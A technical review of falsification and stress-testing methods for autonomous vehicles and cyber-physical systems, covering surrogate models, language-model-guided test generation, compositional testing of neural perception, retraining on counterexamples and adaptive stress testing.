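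FlexiFal needs many simulations to find a first counterexample because it starts by collecting random data. For one requirement on a line of five cars, it needed 170 simulations on average, while the fastest tool in the 2024 competition needed three. Kundu and colleagues also chose the size of the initial dataset for each requirement by trial and error, and the reported counts do not appear to include those trials. Still, the tree found counterexamples for 33 of 37 requirements, including a fuel-control requirement that most other tools failed to falsify.

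FlexiFal can also use a neural network as the surrogate and search it with algorithms designed to fool image classifiers. If a counterexample is spurious, FlexiFal excludes that input from the search but does not retrain the network. This version succeeded on 14 of the 24 requirements it could handle, and training a network took up to 4.3 hours.

FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine instead. For the gearbox, it allows three throttle values and two brake values, which can change every two seconds, and divides the outputs into ranges using the limits in the requirement. A model checker can then examine all the machine's possible behaviours, and FalCAuN can reuse the same machine for other requirements. However, a coarse division of time can hide what happens between control points. FalCAuN reported a counterexample to one of the five-car requirements in all ten runs, but the competition's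 independent checker did not confirm these counterexamples.

FReaK uses a Koopman surrogate, which turns a nonlinear system into a linear one by tracking extra quantities. Suppose that at each step x becomes 0.9x and y becomes 0.5y + x², which is nonlinear because of the square. If the model also tracks z = x², then z becomes 0.81z and y becomes 0.5y + z, so every rule is linear. For most real systems, a finite list of extra quantities gives only an approximation. Because the model is linear, FReaK can compute the set of states the model can reach, then use an exact optimisation method to find the model's least robust trajectory.

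This approach needs very few simulations. FReaK needed an average of 4.8 simulations for AT1, and in the 2025 competition it was the best tool on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues later used for comparison. It did not take part in 2026.

### Choosing between a fast simulator and a slow one

Developers of driving software often already have a simpler, faster simulator that can stand in for the slow one. A low-fidelity simulator may give the car the exact positions of nearby objects and move vehicles by basic geometry. A high-fidelity one generates artificial sensor data and models the physics in detail. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combines the two by learning when they are likely to produce the same test verdict.

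The SimFusion tool first runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict from a scenario's parameters whether the two will agree. A genetic algorithm then generates new scenarios. SimFusion runs each one in the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the slow one otherwise. The classifier has an easier task than a surrogate because it does not have to predict what the car will do.

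Sorokin and colleagues tested two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. The fast simulators were 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the slow ones. In an initial sample of 592 scenarios, the fast and slow simulators' verdicts agreed 78.5% of the time for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. They report that most disagreements were failures missed by the fast simulator, but the precision and recall figures in the same paper imply that false alarms were more common than missed failures.

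The table shows the average number of failures the slow simulator confirmed per run. Within each scenario, every method had the same search time. The surrogate method predicts the score and skips the slow simulator when the prediction is clear enough.

| Scenario | Fast simulator only | Slow simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian (Autoware Mini) | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
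| Cut-in (Autoware Mini) | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change (FrenetiX) | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the slow simulator alone while using that simulator 31% less. The failures it found were also more varied than the surrogate's. When Sorokin and colleagues grouped the pedestrian failures by similarity, SimFusion's covered 94% of the groups and the surrogate's covered 11%.

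The classifier seems to account for only part of the improvement. SimFusion found 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that chose the simulator at random. If these are relative increases, the random version would have found about 36 failures in the highway scenario, still more than twice as many as the slow simulator alone. This does not fit the paper's conclusion that the gains come from the learned model rather than from combining two simulators.

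In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion found 38% more failures than the slow simulator alone, despite running slightly fewer tests (305 against 320), so saved time does not fully explain the gain either. Scores from the fast simulator may have guided the genetic algorithm towards more dangerous scenarios, but the experiments do not establish this.

SimFusion also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% of the pedestrian tests and 16% of the highway tests failed in the slow one. Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini also took 7.4 hours. Spreading that time over six three-hour searches raises the time per pedestrian failure from 44 to 62 seconds. With only one search, it would be about 150 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds for the slow simulator alone. SimFusion therefore makes sense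 mainly for a developer who will search the same scenario many times.

### Asking a language model for the next test

LLM-Falsifier, by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, uses a language model as the search rule in the usual falsification loop. A surrogate has to learn about the system from simulations, but a language model already contains relevant knowledge that the tool can use, such as that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster. After each simulation, the tool adds the input and its robustness to the prompt, which keeps the ten most recent tests, and the model generates one new input. There is no initial random sample, so the model also generates the first test.

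Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compared four versions of the prompt, each adding to the one before:

- **Numbers only:** the allowed range of each numbered input, and the robustness of earlier tests.
- **Names and formula:** the requirement in STL, and the names of the signals, such as throttle, brake and speed.
- **Output traces:** the values of the relevant outputs at the control points in each earlier test.
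- **Critical time:** the moment that determined the robustness, and the output values at that moment.

The tool finds the critical time by applying the robustness rules and recording which moment supplied each minimum or maximum. When time operators are nested, it follows them to the innermost one. In the paper's example, a signal must be non-negative at some point between 1 and 3 seconds after every moment in the first 10 seconds. The requirement comes closest to failing at second 2, but the signal value that sets the score occurs at second 3, so the critical time is second 3.

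For the near miss on AT1, the robustness of 0.42 came from a speed of 119.6 at 20 seconds. The full prompt includes this explanation, while a numerical search method would receive only the 0.42.

The table shows part of the comparison, which used OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano model. Each figure is the average number of simulations in successful runs, with the number of successes out of ten in brackets if any run failed. Each run was limited to 100 simulations. AT6a requires that if engine speed stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. AT6b is similar, but the car's speed must stay below 50 for the first 8 seconds. CC3 and CC5 concern the gaps between five cars, and AT54 concerns staying in fourth gear.

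| Requirement | Numbers only | + names and formula | + output traces | + critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 25.2 (9) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AT6a | 42.6 (7) | 33.9 (9) | 15.3 | 9.7 |
| AT6b | 60.2 (5) | 50.7 (9) | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| CC3 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CC5 | 12.0 | 59.0 (5) | 49.5 (4) | 29.0 (7) |
| AT54 | none | none | none | none |

Names and the formula made the biggest difference on AT1 and CC3, where a good first guess is enough. The output traces helped more on AT6a and AT6b, where the input has to make the car fast while keeping the engine slow. On CC5 the extra information made the search worse, and on AT54 no prompt worked. The gear requirements leave the score flat, which hinders a language model as well as a numerical search.

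For the main comparison, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used the larger gpt-5-mini with more reasoning. They ranked tools by number of successful runs, then by average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties with FReaK. Some gains were large, such as 9 simulations instead of 110 for a requirement on all the gaps between the five cars, but others were small, such as 4.8 instead of 5.9 for AT6c, a variant of AT6a.

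The larger model did better mainly on difficult requirements. For the requirement on all the gaps, gpt-5-mini succeeded in all ten runs, gpt-5-nano in one, and the open model gpt-oss-20b in none. However, gpt-oss-20b needed the fewest simulations on CC5, 8.9 against 17.1 for gpt-5-mini. Because gpt-5-mini also had a higher reasoning setting than the other two, the comparison does not separate the effect of the model from that of the extra reasoning.

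Running fewer simulations does not always save time. On the gearbox, each step with gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds. For AT6c, gpt-5-mini would take about six and a half minutes to save 1.1 simulations compared with FReaK. Ignoring FReaK's own computation time, this saves time only if one simulation takes about six minutes or more.

GLLMPro, which entered the 2026 competition, uses OpenAI's GPT-5 in a similar way but asks for up to eight inputs at a time. A guard checks that each proposed input has the right format, lies within the allowed ranges and has not been run before. It discards inputs that fail before they are simulated, so they do not count towards the simulation budget. The guard compares values to 14 digits, so it stops exact repeats but lets through an input that differs trivially from an earlier one.

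On AT1, GLLMPro found a counterexample in all ten runs, each time with its first simulation. Uniform random testing found none in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations. But on five other gearbox and five-car requirements, random testing needed fewer simulations on average. Three of these were about gears. Random testing averaged 20.5 simulations against GLLMPro's 36.4 for staying in first gear, 1.5 against 1.7 for third and 47.9 against 161 for fourth. GLLMPro and LLM-Falsifier used different input shapes, so their figures are not directly comparable.

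### Why the first guesses succeed

LLM-Falsifier also found a counterexample with its first simulation in every run on six requirements. A numerical search has no results to work from at that point, so it can't explain these successes. The language model may have used engineering knowledge suggested by the signal names, or memorized the benchmarks during training. Some of the failures may also be easy to find.

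The table covers the six requirements and includes comparisons with uniform random testing and gpt-5-nano. As before, the figures are the average number of simulations in successful runs. In NNx, a neural network controls the position of a magnet. In F16, an aircraft must avoid the ground, and the search chooses its initial roll, pitch and yaw.

| Requirement | gpt-5-mini, full prompt | gpt-5-nano, full prompt | gpt-5-nano, numbers only | Uniform random |
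|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (car speed) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 25.2 (9) | none |
| AT2 (engine speed) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| CC1 (largest gap between two cars) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 11.4 | 10.4 |
| CC2 (gap must keep reaching 15) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 15.4 |
| NNx (magnet) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
| F16 (aircraft) | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 | none |

Random testing finds three of the six within about 15 simulations on average, so succeeding on the first try saves few simulations there. Success on the other three is more impressive, because ten random runs of up to 1,500 simulations found nothing.

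AT1 is the clearest evidence that the signal names and the formula help. Without them, gpt-5-nano needed about 25 simulations, and with them it usually needed one. The model gpt-oss-20b also tended to solve AT1 at once, and its reasoning is consistent with using this information: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." However, the second prompt adds the names and the formula together, so the experiment does not show how much the names contribute on their own.

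On NNx, gpt-5-nano succeeded at the first attempt in every run with only numbered inputs and their ranges, so names cannot explain that result. Names also made almost no difference for gpt-5-nano on F16. A likely reason for its success is that language models tend to propose simple inputs, such as a constant signal or one with every value at its limit, which uniform random testing almost never produces. If a failure requires four values each to be in the top tenth of their range, a random draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting that condition, while setting every value to its maximum always meets it. Testing a few such inputs before the search would be a baseline that needs few simulations, but neither LLM-Falsifier nor GLLMPro was compared with one.

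There is less evidence that the language model is good at searching with the score alone. For AT6a and its three variants, random testing would succeed in about 23 of 40 runs limited to 100 simulations each, judging by its averages. With numbers only, gpt-5-nano succeeded in 28, a difference that could be due to chance. With the full prompt it succeeded in all 40, and much of the improvement came after the output traces were added. On these requirements, the language model does seem to learn from earlier tests when the prompt includes the system's output traces.

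It is harder to rule out that the language models had memorized the answers. The gearbox benchmark dates from about 2015, the competition has published yearly reports since 2017, and its models and validation results are in a public repository. The language models' training data may well include AT1 and descriptions of how to violate it. Memorization did not provide an answer for every published requirement, since LLM-Falsifier never succeeded on the first-gear requirement with any of the three models. But AT1 is also one of the easiest requirements to violate by ordinary reasoning, so success on it could come from either memorization or reasoning.

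One way to test for memory is to change the names in a task. *ALIAS* (2026) does this for a different kind of task, in which language models write formal specifications of software in TLA+. It compares each model's accuracy on 111 tasks before and after their identifiers are replaced. No such test has been reported for LLM-Falsifier or GLLMPro. The numbers-only prompt comes closest, but it removes the formula as well as the names.

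For falsification, renaming signals alone would not show whether a language model is remembering published answers or using engineering knowledge. Changing "throttle" to "input 1" would remove clues to both, so either loss could explain a worse result. A better test, which neither study includes, would use an unpublished system with meaningful signal names, where engineering knowledge still helps but there is no published answer to remember.

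## Failures that begin in a learned component

The searches described so far vary a few parameters, such as speeds and distances, and treat the whole vehicle as a black box. If the vehicle drives by camera, its developer may also want to know which images make the neural network fail. There are too many possible images to search directly. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers, each from 0 to 255, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera on a road would record.

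Even on realistic images, many errors do no harm. A detector that misses a distant car in one frame may find it in the next, with plenty of time left to brake. A developer therefore can't tell from a list of misclassified images which errors cause crashes.

### Perfect perception and useless perception

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, narrow the search to situations in which perception decides the outcome. Their method, compositional falsification, works as follows:

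1. Replace the network with perfect perception and simulate the system over the ordinary parameters. Any failure is already a counterexample, and the network is not to blame for it.
2. Replace the network with one that is always wrong, and simulate the same situations again.
3. Keep the situations that pass with perfect perception but fail when perception is always wrong. These form the region of uncertainty.
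4. Generate images of situations in that region, and look for ones that the real network misclassifies.
5. Simulate the complete system in those situations. If it fails, the search has found a counterexample. If not, update the region and return to step 4.

Steps 1 and 2 need no images, and step 4 needs no driving simulation. Step 4 describes each image with a few numbers, such as a car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. It samples these numbers evenly, runs the network on the resulting images and fits a simple map of where the network goes wrong. It adds samples until the map is accurate enough.

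The main test involved a car with an emergency braking system approaching a stationary car. Its starting speed ranged from 0 to 40 miles per hour and its starting distance from 0 to 60 metres. The distance between the cars had to stay above zero. The system used radar to measure distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that it relied on a camera and an image classifier. Because the classifier mattered only beyond 30 metres, the search could ignore all shorter starting distances.

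Dreossi and colleagues mapped the errors of two general-purpose classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, using 1,000 images. On 300 new images, the maps disagreed with the networks 8.7% and 17.3% of the time. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, so they simulated dark scenes with the car there. Three of these scenes ended in a crash:

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness, car in the middle | Robustness, car to one side |
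|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | not reported |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | 9.09 |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | 12.41 |

Robustness here is the smallest distance to the obstacle. A value of −24.60 apparently means that the simulated vehicle carried on through the obstacle, so the number is a poor measure of crash severity. The last column is good evidence that the classifier caused the crashes, because moving the car to where AlexNet recognised it prevented them at the same speed and distance.

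Other errors were harmless. Three more candidates, including one at 28 miles per hour and 50 metres, passed with margins of 7.4 to 9.9. Inception-v3 missed a car 4.88 metres away, but this made no difference because the radar covered that distance. Starting that close, the vehicle crashed at 4 miles per hour or more regardless of the classifier's output.

How many of a network's errors matter depends on the rest of the system. In a second experiment, a car in a driving simulator relied on one small network to recognise cows and had no radar to compensate for the network's mistakes. The network was 95% accurate on its validation images. Dreossi and colleagues varied the cow's position, its rotation and the redness of the image, and most of the misclassified images they tried led to a collision.

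Neither experiment compares the method with a direct search of the complete system, so it is unclear how many simulations the method saves. The method can also miss failures, because step 3 excludes situations that are safe under both perfect and always-wrong perception. The vehicle might still crash in such a situation if the network repeatedly detects and loses a car, and the brakes release each time it loses the car.

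"Always wrong" is also hard to define for a detector that reports positions, because it could place a car 1 metre or 50 metres from the truth. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a perception error model instead:

```
PEM(W) = W + ε
```

W is the true environment and ε is the error, which may be a random jump, measurement noise or a bias of limited size. A tester can then examine errors between the two extremes, but the quality of the results depends on how closely ε matches the real network's mistakes.

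### Covering arrays and Sim-ATAV

Some of the choices that affect a detector, such as a car's model or a pedestrian's clothing, have no natural order, so a search that makes small changes has little to guide it. The effect of one choice can also depend on the others. In a scene from *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019), a detector finds both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When both colours change to white, it misses the car. When the car model then changes too, it finds the car but misses the pedestrian.

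A covering array is a short list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two parameters, or any three or more if the tester wants stronger coverage. For example, three parameters with two values each have eight possible combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Car colour | Car model | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Saloon | Clear |
| 2 | White | Van | Fog |
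| 3 | Blue | Saloon | Fog |
| 4 | Blue | Van | Clear |

White and blue each appear with both models and in both kinds of weather, and each model appears in both kinds of weather. But if the detector fails only on white vans in clear weather, these tests miss the fault, because that failure occurs only when three particular values are combined.

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) describes Sim-ATAV, a testing framework that combines covering arrays with simulated annealing. In the test scenario, a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, crosses most of the road and turns back. The ego vehicle relies on SqueezeDet, a small network that draws boxes around objects in camera images. The scenario has 13 discrete parameters, such as colours, car models and fog, and three continuous ones.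 With the continuous parameters limited to four values each, there are 31.25 billion combinations, but a covering array includes all 2,562 pairs of values in 47 tests.

Tuncali and colleagues compared three strategies, with 20 trials of 200 simulations each:

- Uniform random testing over all the parameters.
- The 47 covering-array tests, followed by 153 tests that keep the discrete values of the most promising cases and draw the continuous values at random.
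- The same 47 tests, followed by 153 in which simulated annealing chooses the continuous values.

Ordinary collisions were easy to find in this scenario, so the target was a robustness as close to zero as possible, meaning a near miss or a very slow collision. Simulated annealing came closest on average, and uniform random testing was furthest away. The gain from annealing is clear because the last two strategies differ only in whether they use it. The benefit of the covering array is less certain because both strategies that used it also concentrated on promising cases. Starting with 47 random tests and then concentrating in the same way would have separated the two effects.

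The 2019 study ran 195 covering-array tests on a simpler pedestrian scenario, then up to 300 annealing tests per requirement, starting from the tests that had passed by the smallest margins.

| Requirement | Failures in 195 array tests | Failures added by annealing |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 67 | 5 |
| Camera system detects visible obstacles in time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision soon after a perception error | 67 | 12 |

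About a third of the array tests failed, compared with at most 4% of the annealing tests. Annealing had the harder job of turning passing tests into failing ones, so its lower rate doesn't make it the worse method. For the first requirement, it succeeded from five of seven starting points. Because so many array tests failed, uniform random testing would probably have found some failures quickly too, but the study did not include it.

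The last requirement in the table helps separate perception failures from crashes that no car could avoid, such as those caused by another driver running a red light at high speed. Tuncali and colleagues acknowledge that a crash soon after a perception error does not prove that the error caused it. Rerunning the scene with perfect perception would test this more directly.

### Adding the failures to the training data

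The obvious way to repair a network after a search finds misclassified images is to train it on them. The simulator placed every object, so it can label the images automatically. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, tried this with SqueezeDet. Their image generator placed one to three cars on a road background, with 14 parameters for details such as positions, brightness and contrast. They trained the network on 1,500 random images and tested it on 750 others. Precision, the share of reported cars that were real, was 98.5%, and recall, the share of real cars reported, was 98.4%. They then searched for images on which precision or recall fell below 75%.

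An error table records the features of each misclassified image, such as the car model, background and brightness. In one table of 500 failures, a white car driving away on a forest road, with the other cars facing the camera, appeared 13 times (2.6%). Dreossi and colleagues conclude that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads, but this is too strong because the table leaves out the images the network got right. If the same arrangement also made up 2.6% of those, the network would be no more likely to misclassify it than other images.

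Their analysis of numerical features is also inconsistent. They look for the direction in which the failures vary most. They first say that a feature with a large value in that direction matters little, but later treat a large value as a sign that the network is sensitive to the feature.

The table still helped find more failures. Sampling guided by it produced 329 misclassified images in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for uniform random sampling and 287 for the evenly spaced Halton sequence.

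For the main retraining experiment, Dreossi and colleagues generated 1,500 counterexamples with each of four sampling methods. They added half to the original training data and kept the other half for testing. The results below are for a test set that mixes counterexamples from all four methods.

| Training data | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,500 images | 64.1 | 76.3 |
| With half the originals cropped, flipped and blurred | 69.9 | 81.4 |
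| Plus 750 random counterexamples | 77.0 | 88.2 |
| Plus 750 Halton counterexamples | 79.8 | 88.3 |
| Plus 750 cross-entropy counterexamples | 78.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus 750 random counterexamples kept apart from each other | 76.7 | 88.2 |
| Plus 250 images guided by the error table | 76.6 | 88.1 |

The counterexamples helped more than altered copies of old images. However, the original network had got every test image wrong. Another network would probably do better on these images even without better training data, because it would make somewhat different mistakes. The comparison also didn't include a network trained on 750 new images not selected for difficulty, so the gain may come partly from having more scenes.

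In a further experiment, Dreossi and colleagues searched for images that the best new network misclassified after each round of retraining. They used half of these images for the next round of training and half for testing. The table shows precision in per cent.

| Network | Original test set | Failures of the original network | Failures after round 1 | Failures after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
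| Original | 98.5 | 69.6 | | |
| After round 1 | 98.8 | 82.0 | 59.2 | |
| After round 2 | 99.0 | 86.5 | 82.2 | 53.1 |
| After round 3 | 99.7 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 87.9 |

Each search found new failures, so the earlier repairs had not removed them all. The low precision on these new images does not mean that the network was getting worse, because the search had selected them for low scores. Search time is a better indication of whether the repairs helped. Dreossi and colleagues took about 6, 14 and 26 hours to generate the three sets, and abandoned the fourth after more than 50. If the sets were similar in size and the sampling speed stayed the same, failures were less than a quarter as common in the third search as in the first. This estimate applies only to images from this generator, which has 35 backgrounds and 36 car models.

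### Turning one failure into a broader scenario

A developer can also write a scenario that describes what several failures have in common, and train on new images generated from it. *Scenic* reports two experiments of this kind with SqueezeDet, using scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

One experiment concerned cars that partly hide each other. The baseline network trained on 5,000 images from an existing dataset. Replacing 250 of them (5%) with images of overlapping cars generated with Scenic raised precision on 200 separate overlapping-car images from 62.8% to 68.9%, and recall from 65.7% to 67.3%. Both figures stayed about the same on the ordinary test set. These are averages over eight training runs. The gain in precision is only about as large as the baseline's reported spread of 6.1 points, and the gain in recall is well within the spread for recall.

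The other experiment started from a single image in which the network mistook one car for three. Fremont and colleagues varied one or two features at a time and found that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed to the error. They then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images and tested each network on 400 general images.

| Replacement images | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
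|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Altered copies of the failed image | 78.7 | 92.1 |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4 | 91.6 |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0 | 92.1 |

The broader scenario gave the best precision, with slightly lower recall. Retraining on copies of the original failure made the network worse, probably because it overfit to one scene. The test images came from general scenarios and were not selected for difficulty, so this is a fairer test than reusing old counterexamples. But Fremont and colleagues did not search again for failures in the retrained network.

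### An aircraft that follows the centreline

Better detection does not guarantee that the whole vehicle behaves better. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested this in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), using TaxiNet, an experimental system from Boeing. A camera on the right wing films the runway, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position and angle relative to the centreline, and a handwritten controller steers. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had to come within 1.5 metres of it in 10 seconds, then stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

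In more than 4,000 random runs in the X-Plane flight simulator, TaxiNet met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. Plots of the results showed problems in the early morning, at a runway intersection and on clear afternoons. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the camera image. When Fremont and colleagues turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also reran the counterexamples with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. Every run passed, so the fault was in the network rather than the controller.

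They then trained new networks, keeping the amount of training data the same:

| Version | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New random images from the general scenario | 82% | 3.9% |
| New Halton images from the general scenario | 83% | 0.6% |
| New images with more of the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the original training data with general images covering varied weather, times and positions. Emphasising known failures improved results only a little further, and worsened performance on the rest of the runway. At the intersection, the aircraft now rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline.

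In another experiment, Fremont and colleagues made the comparison missing from the SqueezeDet study. They further trained the version with 82% success, using 20% more images. Adding general images raised success to 85%. Adding images from the failure distribution learned by cross-entropy sampling left it at 82%, and adding only intersection images lowered it to 73%. Concentrating on failures probably helped less because it distorted the training data. In this case, counterexamples were valuable for diagnosis but weren't the best training images.

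The success rates come from new runs across the whole scenario, not just reruns of known failures. The cross-entropy search also tested the retrained version that succeeded in 82% of runs. After about 1,200 runs, the search had put 95% of its probability on starting positions 1,200 to 1,600 metres along the runway, around the intersection, which showed that an old fault had survived retraining. Even the best version failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues consider clearly too many for a safety-critical system, although TaxiNet was only a prototype.

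### Driving models without a separate detector

These experiments used networks that are now old, and many newer driving models do not pass a list of objects from a detector to a controller. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys models that turn inputs such as camera images and instructions into a trajectory or control signals. If such a model has no separate detector, a tester cannot simply replace its perception with the true positions of nearby cars.

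The tester can still change one part of the environment and keep the rest the same. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) compares two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, in steady traffic and in traffic designed to create dangerous situations. Both performed notably worse in the dangerous traffic, and the paper attributes the failures to the other vehicles' behaviour rather than to image quality. The comparison does not show whether the models failed to detect the other vehicles or detected them and responded badly.

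*Cam2Sim* (2026) replaces the CARLA simulator's standard images with images reconstructed from real scenes. A driving system failed all three runs with the standard images and completed all three with the reconstructed ones. An apparent weakness in the driving model can therefore come from the simulator's rendering.

Testing images one at a time is also a poor substitute for testing the whole system. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), UniAD's prediction errors were much larger when its own driving determined the next images than when it processed a recorded drive, especially for predictions further into the future. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) tries to connect the two kinds of test for camera-based steering. It analyses a small network over all the blends of a clear image and a degraded one, aiming to match what the car does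 in simulation. It sets its criterion on a highway in CARLA, then applies it unchanged to a city road. The network has to be small because the analysis needs more computation as the network grows.

Compositional analysis is still used for systems that have a separate perception component. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) calculates worst-case failure probabilities for TaxiNet and a small racing car. TaxiNet's failure probability was extremely high for every sequence that included darkness. The racing car's was 0.069 on a track with four right turns and 0.338 on a track with four left turns, so a developer might accept the car for clockwise tracks only.

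Recent work also repeats the retraining process. *SPHINX* (2026) describes a loop that diagnoses a driving model's failures, generates feasible scenarios that target them, and retrains the model on the old and new data together. The updated model's failures then guide the next round. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) also uses the failures it finds for further training and reports substantial gains in robustness. Its method found 9% more collisions than the strongest alternative on the nuScenes driving dataset and up to 21% more on another, nuPlan.

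*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) trains a driving policy on dangerous scenarios that it can still solve, because a crash that no driver could avoid teaches it little. A policy trained only on replayed traffic crashed in 18.65% of normal scenarios and 40.31% of adversarial ones. Adding solvable dangerous scenarios with a fixed sampling rule reduced the normal crash rate to 14.70%. Choosing them by the policy's predicted chance of success at each stage of training reduced the normal rate further, to 11.80%, and the adversarial rate to 31.37%. Unlike the extra failure images for TaxiNet, these scenarios also improved performance in ordinary conditions. This suggests that how much failures help training depends on which ones are used and when.

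## Finding the likeliest failures

A search guided only by robustness can return a very unlikely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment. A disturbance like this can almost always force a crash, so finding one gives the developer little to fix.

Likeliest-failure analysis addresses this with a probability model of the disturbances, which can include other drivers' decisions. If x₁ to x_T are the disturbances at each time step and s₁ to s_T are the states in which they occur, the likeliest failure is the sequence that maximises

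```
p(x₁ | s₁) · p(x₂ | s₂) · … · p(x_T | s_T)
```

among all the sequences that violate the requirement.

### Ranking two collisions

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a simple probability model for a T-junction where the ego vehicle turns left onto a main road. At each 0.18-second step, a car on the main road has a 97.6% chance of driving normally, a 1% chance of speeding up moderately and a 0.1% chance of switching its turn signal on or off. Other disturbances account for the rest.

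Suppose a run lasts ten steps and the other car, if nothing disturbs it, misses the ego vehicle by 4 metres. In one collision, the other car signals a turn but drives straight on. In another, it speeds up for three steps.

| Disturbances | Outcome | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false signal, nine normal steps | Collision | 0.0008 | −7.1 |
| Three speed-ups, seven normal steps | Collision | 0.00000084 | −14.0 |
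| Ten normal steps | Miss by 4 metres | 0.78 | −0.2 |

The false-signal collision is about 950 times as likely as the speed-up collision. It ranks first even if the speed-up collision is more violent, so the developer should start with how the ego vehicle interprets turn signals.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the likeliest failure by choosing disturbances one step at a time. Lee and colleagues set this up as a Markov decision process, the standard form of a reinforcement-learning problem. The state is that of the whole simulator, the action is the next disturbance, and the simulator computes the state that follows. The reward has three parts:

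```
at each step before the end:       log p(x | s)
if the run ends in a failure:      R_E
if the run ends without one:       −d
```

R_E is a fixed bonus, and d is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing. The logarithms turn the product of probabilities into a sum, which suits reinforcement learning, a method that maximises total reward. The miss distance guides the search before it finds a failure.

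The bonus R_E has to be large enough for failures to outscore harmless runs. With R_E at zero, the false-signal collision in the example scores −7.1, while the undisturbed run scores −0.2 − 4 = −4.2, so the search would rank the harmless run higher. With R_E at 100, the false-signal collision scores 92.9, the speed-up collision 86.0 and the undisturbed run still −4.2. Every failure gets the same bonus, so once the search has found one, it can raise the score only by finding a likelier failure, regardless of severity.

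Any standard reinforcement-learning method can then do the search, but many simulators don't expose their internal state. For those simulators, AST chooses seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same disturbance in the same situation, so replaying a list of seeds from the start returns the simulator to an earlier point. A Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree from these lists. The simulator only has to report the probability of each disturbance, whether a failure occurred and the miss distance.

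Neighbouring seeds can produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot improve a run by adjusting its seed slightly. It has to try new seeds and return to those that worked. AST reports the best run it has found, which may not be the most likely failure.

### Near mid-air collisions

Lee and colleagues developed AST while helping to validate ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. ACAS X was then a prototype meant to replace the older TCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototype as compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the search needed seeds. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

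The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres. For two-aircraft encounters, a statistical model learned from US radar data supplied the starting positions and the probability of each manoeuvre. Simulated pilots obeyed the system's first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulations per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 per encounter. The encounters started in positions chosen to make a near-collision likely, so these figures are not accident rates. In the other encounters, a near-collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it.

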